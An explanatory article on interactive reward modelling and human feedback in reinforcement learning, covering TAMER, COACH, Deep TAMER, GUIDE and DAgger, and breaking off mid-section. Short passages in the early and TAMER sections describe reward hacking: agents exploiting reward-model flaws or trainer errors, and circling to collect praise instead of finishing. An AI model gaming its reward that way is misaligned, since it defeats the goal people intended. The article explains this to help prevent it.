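# Reward modelling with interactive human feedback: corrections and demonstrations while an agent explores

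## Learning a goal from a trainer while the agent explores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a reward, a number that rates each action. In most textbook cases, an engineer writes the rule that produces this number. In interactive reward modelling, a trainer guides the program instead by scoring its attempts, comparing them, correcting them or showing a better way. The trainer does this while the program is still exploring, and the program learns from the feedback as it arrives. Researchers have applied the idea to video games, robots and language models, and much of the work goes under the broader name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The approach is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define, although giving feedback takes up their time.

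### States, rewards and values

Take a robot arm that has to learn to push a plug into a socket. The arm and its control software are the agent. Several times a second the agent receives a description of its situation, the state s (camera images, joint angles, the force at the gripper), and picks an action a, here a movement of a few millimetres. Its policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to taking an action in a state. The simplest one for this task pays 1 when the plug sits fully in the socket and 0 at every other moment. One attempt from start to finish is a trajectory, τ, and its return adds up the rewards along the way:

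R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Reward scores a single moment, whereas the action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would pick. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. If the arm is pressing the plug against blank plastic, lifting the plug off earns no reward, but it has a high value because it makes insertion possible again. A trainer who calls that lift "good" is not reporting its immediate reward, and methods differ considerably in how they interpret such feedback.

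Exploration means trying actions other than the ones that currently look best, in case they turn out better. A common method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time. If the reward stays at 0 until the plug goes in, an agent moving at random may go a very long time before it has anything to learn from. *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on human takeovers, gives undirected exploration as the reason reinforcement learning so often needs so much data. Many algorithms reduce the problem with a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the agent can learn from repeatedly.

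### Why the reward comes from people

Suppose the engineers also reward the arm for bringing the plug close to the socket, so that it can learn before its first success. It may well learn to press the plug against the plate beside the socket. If they then add a penalty for force, the arm may hover near the socket without inserting the plug. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern, in which the extra terms that make a sparse reward learnable also reward behaviour that merely tends to accompany success. The result can be reward hacking, where the agent scores high on its training reward but does badly at what people intended. Inserting a plug is an easy case because everyone agrees on when it is in, whereas nobody can write the reward function for a household robot.

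Demonstrations only partly solve this problem. Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, and an agent that learns from demonstrations alone struggles to outperform the demonstrator. Demonstrations also require someone who can perform the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot play at the athlete's level but whose comments still help the athlete.

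A reward model is a learned function that predicts how good people would judge a state, action or stretch of behaviour to be. It is an approximation, and an agent can hack it like any other reward. An agent may also learn to exploit errors in the trainer's judgment, and researchers still dispute how far human feedback solves the problem. Experiments on Atari games show that agents find the flaws in a reward model that stays fixed, which is one practical reason to keep the trainer involved.

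### Two loops

Passive reward modelling goes through its steps once.

1. Engineers gather recordings of behaviour, from people or from an early version of the agent.
2. People judge the recordings.
3. An algorithm fits a reward model to the judgments.
4. The agent acts, the reward model scores it, the policy changes, and this repeats until training ends.

The whole loop happens within the last step, where no person sees it. Interactive reward modelling adds a person to the loop. The cycle in Kaufmann and colleagues' generic algorithm runs roughly as follows.

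1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores the trajectories.
2. The software picks stretches of this behaviour and asks the trainer about them.
3. The reward model updates on all the answers so far.
4. The agent trains against the updated model, which changes how it acts, and the cycle returns to the first step.

Some interactive methods have no reward model and let the trainer's signal change the policy directly. In others, the trainer watches and gives feedback without being asked. In all of them, the agent's behaviour determines what the trainer sees, and the trainer's feedback in turn determines what the agent does next.

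Suppose the arm starts approaching from the left, where the plug catches on the rim of the socket. If none of the original recordings shows this, the passive reward model's score for it is only an extrapolation, and the agent trains on that score. In the interactive loop, the stored trajectories soon include many caught plugs. The trainer gives them low ratings, and the arm stops approaching from the left. When it then makes a different mistake, the trainer sees that too.

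The passive loop's difficulty is called distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent's own behaviour leads to. It also affects behavioural cloning, the supervised learning of a policy that copies the actions in demonstrations, where small errors compound. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) conclude that giving feedback on the learner's own behaviour should take less human effort than building a fixed data set, because the feedback has to cover only the situations the learner reaches, while a fixed data set has to cover nearly everything that might happen.

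The drawback of this saving is that the reward keeps changing as the agent learns. Behaviour that earned a high reward earlier may earn a low one later, and the training algorithm has to cope with this. Exploration also gains a second purpose, which is to improve the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues ask whether the agent should visit states that currently look good, or states that may be bad but would improve the reward model more.

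The two loops have no sharp border, and a team that collects a new batch of judgments every week falls somewhere between them. Even within the interactive loop, the demands on the trainer vary widely. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to systems in which the agent never has to wait for an answer and the person need not always be present. By contrast, someone who takes over the controls of a moving robot arm has to be present and watching.

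### Who starts, and what changes

The phrase "learning from interventions" partly describes the form of the feedback and suggests that the trainer initiates it, but doesn't specify how the software uses it. These three choices are separate, so a designer can combine them in many ways.

In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call feedback reactive when it answers a query and proactive when the person volunteers it. Answering a query is quicker and easier, while volunteering feedback takes more attention because the trainer must also find the right moment. The two kinds also need to be interpreted differently. Designers know how the system picks its queries, but the trainer decides when to volunteer feedback, so silence may mean either approval or inattention.

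Either the supervisor or the robot can initiate a takeover. *UniIntervene++* (2026) contrasts two older methods, HG-DAgger, in which the supervisor decides when to take control, and ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests a takeover based on estimates of novelty and risk. When robots ask for help, one person can supervise several of them, though Celemin and colleagues add that people who have stopped paying attention need time before they can take over.

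*Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) identifies four places where advice can enter: the reward function, the value function, the policy and the agent's current decision. Suppose the trainer says "good" as a robot arm lifts a plug off a plate. The software can count this as extra reward, treat it as evidence about the value of lifting, or directly raise the probability of lifting. A suggestion such as "try lifting" can also steer only the next action, which affects exploration but not what the agent has learned.

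Software can also use takeovers in different ways. According to *Q-OIL*, earlier methods copied the trainer's actions, derived rewards from them or used them as data for reinforcement learning. *Q-OIL* uses them to direct exploration, while *OHP-RL* (2026) treats them as reference signals that shape each policy update. Two systems can therefore collect identical takeovers and learn at very different speeds. A result that seems to favour one form of feedback over another may depend as much on how the software used the feedback as on its form.

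### What a trainer can do about a misplaced plug

The arm has now come down three millimetres to the left of the socket and is pressing the plug against the plate. A trainer at a keyboard can press a key for "bad". This is the simplest kind of evaluative feedback, which judges what the agent did without indicating what to do instead. Anyone who can see that the plug is in the wrong place can give it. The agent receives a negative score for pressing there and has to find the alternative by itself. Celemin and colleagues point out that one mistaken punishment takes many further signals to undo, because it doesn't indicate the right action.

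Comparisons require even less of the trainer, who watches two short clips, one with the plug caught on the rim and one with it three millimetres off, and picks the better one. The trainer doesn't have to operate the arm or score either clip. But each choice provides at most one bit of information about the clips as a whole, so the software needs many choices to work out which moments made the difference. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that with so little information per label, a reward model can credit the wrong thing, such as a shadow that happens to fall across the successful clips.

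To give a demonstration, the trainer starts over and guides the arm through a complete insertion, by hand or by remote control. This takes skill at both the task and the interface. The recording shows what to do at every moment of the attempt, but it usually does not include the position the agent is stuck in. A competent person does not begin by pressing the plug against the plate, so a clean demonstration does not show how to recover from that.

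Corrections respond to what the agent just did or was about to do. The simplest is a directional hint, such as "more to the right". In one method that Celemin and colleagues describe, the trainer signals only the direction, and a preset parameter fixes the size of the change. The trainer must understand what a change in the action would do but need not be able to perform the task. People used such hints to teach simulated agents to balance a bicycle and to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, although they could do neither by remote control. The method works only where actions vary by amount, since "a bit more" means nothing for a choice between separate buttons.

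If the arm yields to touch, the trainer can push it to the right as it moves. The trainer needs to be within reach and have a rough idea of a better path. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain how a push can also provide information about the reward. Software smoothly bends the arm's planned path so that it passes through the point where the trainer pushed the arm. It then treats the bent path as one the trainer chose over the paths that other pushes would have produced.

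A takeover demands more of the trainer than any other correction. The trainer must watch the arm, judge when it will not recover unaided, and then perform well from an awkward starting position. They take control, lift the plug, shift it, lower it into the socket and hand control back. This gives the agent good actions for the states its own errors lead to. The timing also suggests that something shortly before the takeover displeased the trainer.

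In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections from 120 people who interrupted a robot and supplied a new movement. They built two kinds of comparison from each correction. One ranked the new movement above the one it replaced. The other ranked moments before the interruption, for instance by assuming that each was worse than the one before. Comparisons with the replaced movement were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, those between earlier moments did well at predicting corrections, and the combination did well at both.

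Their method assumes only that a correction improves on what it replaces. That seems wise, because the quality of a takeover depends on how hard the machine is to control. *ROVE* (2026), for example, which deals with humanoid robots, treats takeovers from the start as a mix of good and bad.

Most of these signals fit a single formula, which Jeon and colleagues proposed and which *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses. It treats each signal as a choice c from a set of options, where each option corresponds to some trajectory τ(c). The person tends to choose options with a high return:

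P(c) is proportional to exp(β·R(τ(c)))

The number β measures how reliable the person is. At 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option nearly every time. For a comparison, the options are the two clips. With β = 1, the person chooses a clip whose return is higher by 2 about 88 per cent of the time, and training the reward model means inferring the returns from such choices. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, so one demonstration rules out many more reward functions than one comparison does. For a score of "bad", the options are what the arm did and what the person had expected.

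The weak point is that nobody observes the larger option sets, so they have to be guessed, and Jeon and colleagues concede that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. For example, if the remote control cannot rotate the gripper, a demonstration with a straight gripper is no evidence of whether the trainer wanted it straight.

Celemin and colleagues rank the forms of feedback by how much information each signal carries. From least to most, they are comparisons, scores, directional corrections and corrective demonstrations. The expertise a trainer needs rises in the same order. The ranking is based on argument rather than measurement, and it compares single signals, so it does not show which form teaches most in an hour.

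### Measuring the trainer's effort

Experimenters may measure human effort by counting labels, meaning separate judgments or corrected actions, or by counting minutes of human time. For takeovers, they often report the intervention rate, the share of training steps during which a person is in control. They compare these measures with final success, the share of test attempts that the agent completes without help.

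These numbers can lead to different conclusions. A trainer might sit with the arm for an hour and control it for six minutes, spread over sixty takeovers. The intervention rate would be 10 per cent, but the human time would be the full hour, because the trainer spent the other fifty-four minutes watching. In the same hour, a second person could answer 360 comparisons at ten seconds each while the arm practised in another room. That is six times as many labels if each takeover counts as one, but software recording ten actions a second would get 3,600 labels from the takeovers.

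A falling intervention rate, usually taken as a sign of learning, may also mean that the trainer has grown tired or more tolerant. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) reports that people give feedback less often as training goes on, out of boredom or fatigue. A low rate can also hide the agent's dependence on the trainer. If a trainer guides a robot arm for only the last half-second of every thirty-second attempt to seat a plug, the trainer is in control less than 2 per cent of the time, but the arm may still be unable to seat the plug alone. Only a test without the trainer would reveal this dependence.

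Metz and colleagues count mental load and the knowledge a task demands as part of the effort, alongside time, so an hour from a skilled robot operator and an hour from someone clicking on clips involve different amounts of effort. Many studies avoid using human trainers by simulating one with a program that usually answers from the task's true reward. Such a study can show how many labels a method needs from a trainer that never tires or hesitates, but how long a person would take to supply them has to be measured separately. On a physical robot, even a large reduction in labels may not shorten the session, since the arm still needs thirty seconds for each attempt and, if the method relies on takeovers, someone has to watch every attempt.

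## TAMER: a trainer who scores actions as they happen

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) to learn from a trainer who watches the agent and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they had in mind tasks such as driving, where every failed attempt is expensive, and trainers who know the task but cannot program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the methods behind today's language models, counts TAMER among the first papers to take an approach similar to modern RLHF.

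### From key presses to a policy

Knox and Stone tried TAMER on Tetris, where falling pieces pile up and a line disappears once it has no gaps. The agent decides where each piece lands, and the trainer reacts. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) describes a cycle that repeats at every step.

1. The software adds up the key presses since the last step, counting "good" as positive and "bad" as negative. Call the total h.
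2. If h is not zero, the software compares it with the score that a reward model, Ĥ(s, a), predicted for the action just taken. It then adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. The model predicts a score for each action available in the new state.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

The Tetris agent's model is a weighted sum of features of the board, such as the number of holes in the stack. If the trainer presses "bad" after a placement that leaves a hole, the weight on holes drops, and so does the predicted score of every other placement that would leave one. A few presses can therefore change what the agent does on boards it has never seen. The agent does not learn from the game's own score. It tries something new when bad scores from the trainer push the action it currently rates highest below an alternative, rather than by exploring at random.

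A Tetris piece can take two seconds or more to place, so it is clear which placement a key press refers to. In faster tasks, the agent has already moved on by the time the trainer reacts. Knox and colleagues therefore spread h over the recent steps, weighting each by the probability that a person would take that long to respond. They based the weights on a psychologist's measurements of how quickly people judge what they see. Steps from the last 0.3 seconds get no credit, because people don't react that fast. For example, if three recent steps have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predicted scores of 1, 0 and −1, the weighted prediction is 0.3. If the trainer then presses "good" once, the error is 0.7, and the step with the largest weight influences the adjustment most.

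### Why the agent looks only one step ahead

In checkers, the reward may stay at 0 until the game ends, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to look far ahead. But a person who knows the game can call a move bad as soon as they see it, even if it loses no pieces, because they expect it to hurt the player later. Knox and colleagues therefore treat the trainer's score as a judgment of the action's long-term value. If that is right, the agent doesn't need to add up future scores, so TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0 and picks the action with the highest predicted score. Learning to predict the scores is ordinary supervised learning.

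There is also a practical reason to ignore later scores. People give more praise than blame, so in a task that ends at a goal, an agent that plans far ahead can collect more reward by going in circles than by finishing. Knox and Stone identified this "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each of the ten steps towards the goal, and 0.5 per step while the agent wanders in circles. With γ = 0.99, walking to the goal returns about 9.6 and circling for ever returns 50, so the agent learns to circle. With γ = 0, it compares 1 with 0.5 and keeps walking to the goal.

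Because TAMER looks only one step ahead, the agent depends on the trainer's foresight. If the trainer can't see that a placement will cause trouble twenty pieces later, TAMER has no other way to account for it.

### A fast start and a low ceiling

For the Tetris experiment, Knox and Stone told trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and about fifteen of training. Knox and colleagues then compared the results with published figures for four methods that learned without a trainer.

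| Method | Lines cleared per game, at game 3 | Lines cleared per game, at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (2004) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration (1996) | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm (2004) | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning (2006) | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

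Measuring training by the number of games slightly favours TAMER, because good games last longer, and clearing 66 lines takes about 165 pieces. Even so, three of the other methods were still playing at random at game 100, long after a TAMER trainer would have finished.

The low peak has several possible causes. Knox and colleagues expected the trainer's knowledge to limit the agent, and noticed that trainers usually find any of a range of policies good enough. A satisfied trainer has little reason to keep correcting small faults, and TAMER can't detect them from the game's score because it doesn't use the score. The figure of 66 also reflects a short session and an early model. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) gave the agent more features and let people train it for up to a week. With the standard interface, those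 agents averaged 926.5 lines, fourteen times the original figure, though the genetic algorithm's peak is still more than 600 times higher.

One remedy is to use the trainer's feedback to get the agent off to a fast start, and the task's own reward after that. Knox and Stone later combined the two, and Li and colleagues note that the combination can do better than either source alone. It requires a task whose reward somebody can write down.

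### How people give scores

TAMER depends on trainers using key presses the way the software interprets them. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had already found reasons to doubt that people do this. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. The task had about 10,000 states, and Sophie learned action values in the standard way, treating the trainer's scores as rewards. People dragged the mouse to send a score between −1 and 1, and could attach it to a particular object. All but one taught the task successfully.

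On average, 69.8 per cent of the scores were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so her progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Some told the experimenters they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people stopped punishing Sophie because she did not visibly react.

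People also scored actions that had not happened yet. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf to show Sophie what to pick up next, although they had been instructed only to give feedback. An algorithm that credits such a score to her previous action learns the wrong thing.

The third finding is that trainers seem to adjust their effort to what they think the agent can use. The number of scores per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall as the session went on, a decline that Akalin and Loutfi put down to boredom and fatigue. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback because they had realised it was working, even if Sophie didn't respond at once. But many stopped attaching scores to objects when they found that it made no difference.

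Later work has also found that trainers lean towards praise. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), students trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley, and 66.22 per cent of the scores they gave were positive. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines how a robot's appearance relates to this bias.

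Bignold and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether scoring is the best kind of feedback to ask people for. Ten students scored the car's last action, and ten others told it which way to accelerate next. Those who suggested actions were right about twice as often and gave advice on more than twice as many steps. Timing may explain much of the difference in accuracy. Each student had half a second per step to respond. A "go left" that came one step late was usually still good advice, but a late "bad" was applied to a different action. However, the task unusually favoured suggestions, because it had one simple rule that the experimenters explained beforehand.

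### What happens when the agent shows its progress

Li and colleagues tested whether a better interface could keep trainers involved. They recruited 70 people over the internet to train a Tetris agent whenever they liked over seven days, and analysed data from the 51 who took part properly. One group saw the ordinary game. A second also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game. A third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the current board was unlike any the trainer had scored before. The learning algorithm was the same for everyone and used neither chart.

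| Display | Trainers | Extra training time | Extra feedback | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 16 | – | – | 926.5 |
| Lines cleared | 16 | 220% | 165% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 128% | 390% | 645.1 |

Both charts made people train for longer and give more feedback. The group whose agents played worst gave the most feedback, although the differences in final play were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues think that people in this group were trying to lower the uncertainty bar, which meant scoring odd-shaped stacks that a good player would rarely face. The people whose chart showed lines cleared concentrated on a narrower range of boards. If this explanation is right, the number of labels is a poor measure of how much a trainer has taught.

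### Scores that depend on the agent's skill

Knox and colleagues conjectured that a trainer's scoring is "a moving target". For example, someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall might first reward it for approaching the wall, then only for touching the wall, then for touching it higher up. TAMER gives more weight to recent scores, but its model still assigns one score to each action in each state. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that such a model is the wrong kind.

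They tested the point with a virtual dog that had to cross a grid to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. Online participants scored each step on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to 50, for praise and treats. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, without their knowledge. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog took a long detour round it, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe path. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Everyone therefore scored the same first step in that round, but its average score was 9.8 from people who had watched the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched the alright dog, and −10.8 from those who had watched the good one.

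MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such scores estimate the advantage, which is how much more an action is worth than the agent's usual choice. Suppose walking through the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest path 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that usually walks through the green, but −4 for one that usually takes the shortest path. This could also explain why trainers often give less feedback as training goes on, even if they stay attentive. Once the agent always takes the best action, that action is its usual choice and has an advantage of 0, so the trainer has no reason to praise it.

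If scores equalled the advantage, a dog that already takes the detour would score about 0, because it is doing no better or worse than usual. Yet these dogs received the lowest average score. The experiment gives strong evidence that scores depend on the agent's earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that they equal the advantage.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, has no reward model. When the trainer gives a score f, it changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

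θ ← θ + α·f·∇log π(a | s)

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely, and α sets the step size. A positive score makes the action more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. This is a standard reinforcement learning update, with the trainer's score replacing the usual estimate of the advantage. If the scores equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. The trainer has to judge the agent's current skill by watching it.

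### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave scores of +1, +4 or −1 with a games controller. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the software applied each score to the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also applied the score to the actions before that, with less strength the further back they were. The strength halved about every half-second for a +1 or −1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for a +4, so the trainer could use a +4 to reward a whole sequence of actions.

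The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including testing. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball: following it, hiding from it, and keeping a set distance from it by approaching and backing away. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away, then to do the same with a cylinder, after which the robot went back and forth between the two. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then gave a score of +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

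TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, because it kept forgetting what it had learned earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the problem. They used many quick presses, which added up to a high score, to reward the robot for staying still near the ball. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it drove off. The single press scored lower than TAMER's estimate for staying still, so it pulled that estimate below the one for driving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive score makes the action more likely.

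Two minutes per behaviour is very little human time, but the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how the algorithm worked. A newcomer would probably need longer, though the experiment does not show how much. MacGlashan and colleagues present the results as qualitative and give no success rates.

### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

The TurtleBot depended on hand-designed image features for the ball and the cylinder. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) kept TAMER's one-step rule but replaced its weighted sum with a deep neural network that takes the game screen as input. Such networks usually need far more data than a person can provide, so Warnell and colleagues reduced what the trainer had to teach. Before any scoring, they trained part of the network on screens from random play to compress the 51,200 pixels of two successive frames into 100 numbers. While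 the trainer gave scores, the software stored each one and learned from it repeatedly.

Nine people tested the system on the Atari game Bowling. Each played two games, practised scoring an agent's actions for ten minutes and then trained a fresh agent for fifteen, giving roughly 1,000 scores. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes of training and a professional games tester's score after fifteen. Six of the nine agents finished with higher scores than their trainers, so people were evidently better at judging throws than at bowling.

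In fifteen minutes, neither the original TAMER nor two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned anything useful from the same screens. In published results, algorithms of that kind had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. Unlike in Tetris, the method with a trainer both started faster and scored higher. Bowling is a favourable case, though, because the game's reward is rare and a trainer can easily see what went wrong. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game.

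Timing mattered here too, because trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before scoring, two to four seconds after the action that decided the throw. Spreading credit evenly over the actions taken about 0.2 to 4 seconds before each score worked better than the reaction-time curve that Knox and Stone had suggested, which gave those decisive actions too little weight.

### GUIDE: fifty untrained trainers

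Most of these studies used a handful of trainers, often including the system's designers. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks and paid them $20 each. They hovered the mouse over a scale from bad to good instead of pressing keys, so every step received a score. They did this for ten minutes per game while a second network learned to predict their scores. That network then supplied the scores for another ten minutes.

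GUIDE adds the trainer's score to the task's own reward and trains DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the total, with γ set to 0.99. Knox and colleagues advised against this in 2009, warning that mixing the two signals throws away what is special about human judgment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still describes the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward as the central theoretical contribution of this line of work. GUIDE may avoid the positive circuits problem because each step in its two maze games subtracts 1 point and a trainer's score is at most 1, so the agent can never gain reward overall by wandering about.

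In Bowling, GUIDE was only slightly ahead of DDPG alone. In the two maze games, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch a fleeing opponent, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher, and it matched reinforcement learning without a trainer in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it also beat an improved Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. Part of the gain came from exploration. In the treasure game, guided agents were already searching the maze more efficiently after two minutes, although agents without a trainer eventually searched as efficiently. A reward designed by experts, based on distance and the area explored, still led to better results than the human scores.

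Results varied widely between trainers. Before the experiment, everyone took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mental rotation, and the 15 who scored highest trained better agents than the group as a whole. Studies with only nine trainers, or with an author as the sole trainer, can easily miss such differences.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the same 50 people's scores and found that one person could score two nearly identical moments very differently if they were far apart in the session. A model trained to predict the raw scores has to fit these contradictions. Ji and Chen instead assumed that a person's standards hold steady for about five seconds. They turned the ten scores from each five-second window into 45 comparisons of which moment was better, counting a pair as equal if its scores were within 5 per cent of the full range. They trained the reward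 model on these comparisons rather than on the raw scores.

This method improved on GUIDE in all three games when it used the scores of the 15 best testers, but it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game when it used everyone's scores. Ji and Chen then took a vote across the 50 people's reward models on each comparison and trained a new model on the results. The new model did best of all the methods, and in both maze games it beat the reward that the experts had designed. It required no new human time, but for each maze game it relied on ten minutes of scoring from each of 50 people, or more than eight hours in total.

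## DAgger: an expert who supplies actions where the learner goes

An agent that receives only scores has to find better actions by itself. A trainer who can do the task well, called the expert in the imitation literature, can supply those actions directly. The simplest way is behavioural cloning from recorded demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A linear controller set the steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. The kart kept falling off, and training on more laps of human driving did not help because they contained so few recoveries from mistakes.

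### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose a drive lasts T steps, and each step costs 0 on the road and 1 off it. A cloned policy π picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the agent is in those same states, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. That mistake may take the agent somewhere no demonstration covers and spoil every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Adding this up over the T steps at which the first mistake could happen gives

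J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert's policy.

On a drive of 200 steps with an error rate of 0.001 per step, an agent whose mistakes did not affect later steps would average one mistake every five drives. If a mistake instead puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive, the car spends an average of about 19 steps per drive there. The bound is 40 steps because it counts every mistake as spoiling the whole drive, even one on the last step. For a drive of 400 steps the average is about 71, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the time in the ditch.

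The cost grows more slowly if the agent learns to act well in the states it reaches itself. Let ε now be its error rate in those states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine that the agent drives the first few steps and the expert finishes. Handing over one step later raises the cost only if the agent's action on that step differs from the expert's. On average this happens with probability ε, and it adds at most u. It takes T such changes to get from a drive that is all expert to one that is all agent, so

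J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

If the expert can always get back on the road within five steps, u is 5. The bound is then 1 for the 200-step drive and 2 for the 400-step drive. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound for the 200-step drive is 40 again.

The comparison makes the second bound look slightly better than it should, because the two error rates apply to different states. A policy that copies the expert well in the middle of the road may do worse at the edge, where the right action is harder to learn. Even with an error rate ten times higher, the second bound would be 10, compared with 40 for the first.

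### The algorithm

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' procedure for reaching a low error rate in the agent's own states.

1. The expert performs the task while the software records each state and action.
2. Supervised learning fits a policy to all the data so far.
3. The new policy controls the agent for one or more runs, and the software records the states it reaches.
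4. The expert supplies the action they would have taken in each of those states.
5. The software adds these pairs to the data and returns to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, the developers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In step 3, the software can also execute the expert's action instead of the agent's with probability β, which shrinks each round. Without this, a poor early policy may fill the data with states that no later policy will visit.

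The linear bound depends on several assumptions. The expert must be able to give the right action in any state the agent reaches. Some policy that the model can represent must fit all those actions well, because ε in the final guarantee is the error of the best such policy. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. The training loss must also be strongly convex, which holds for regularised linear models but not for deep networks. Strong convexity makes retraining on all the data a "no-regret" method, one whose average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that such bounds do not guarantee good performance from a given finite amount of data.

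With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after fifteen. Each round used one lap of about 1,000 labels, so fifteen rounds amount to about 50 minutes of driving. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that picks at random among several policies, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., with a simulated trainer that could read the game's internal state and plan ahead. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger learned to get unstuck, and after twenty rounds of 5,000 labels each it covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in a stage. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. Earlier predictions affected the input in that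 task only through the previous letter, so one mistake was unlikely to cause others.

### Labelling without feeling the effect

A planning program can easily name the right action in any state. But a person steering a car relies on feeling it respond, and in DAgger's simplest form their steering doesn't control the car. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested whether people can supply good labels under these conditions.

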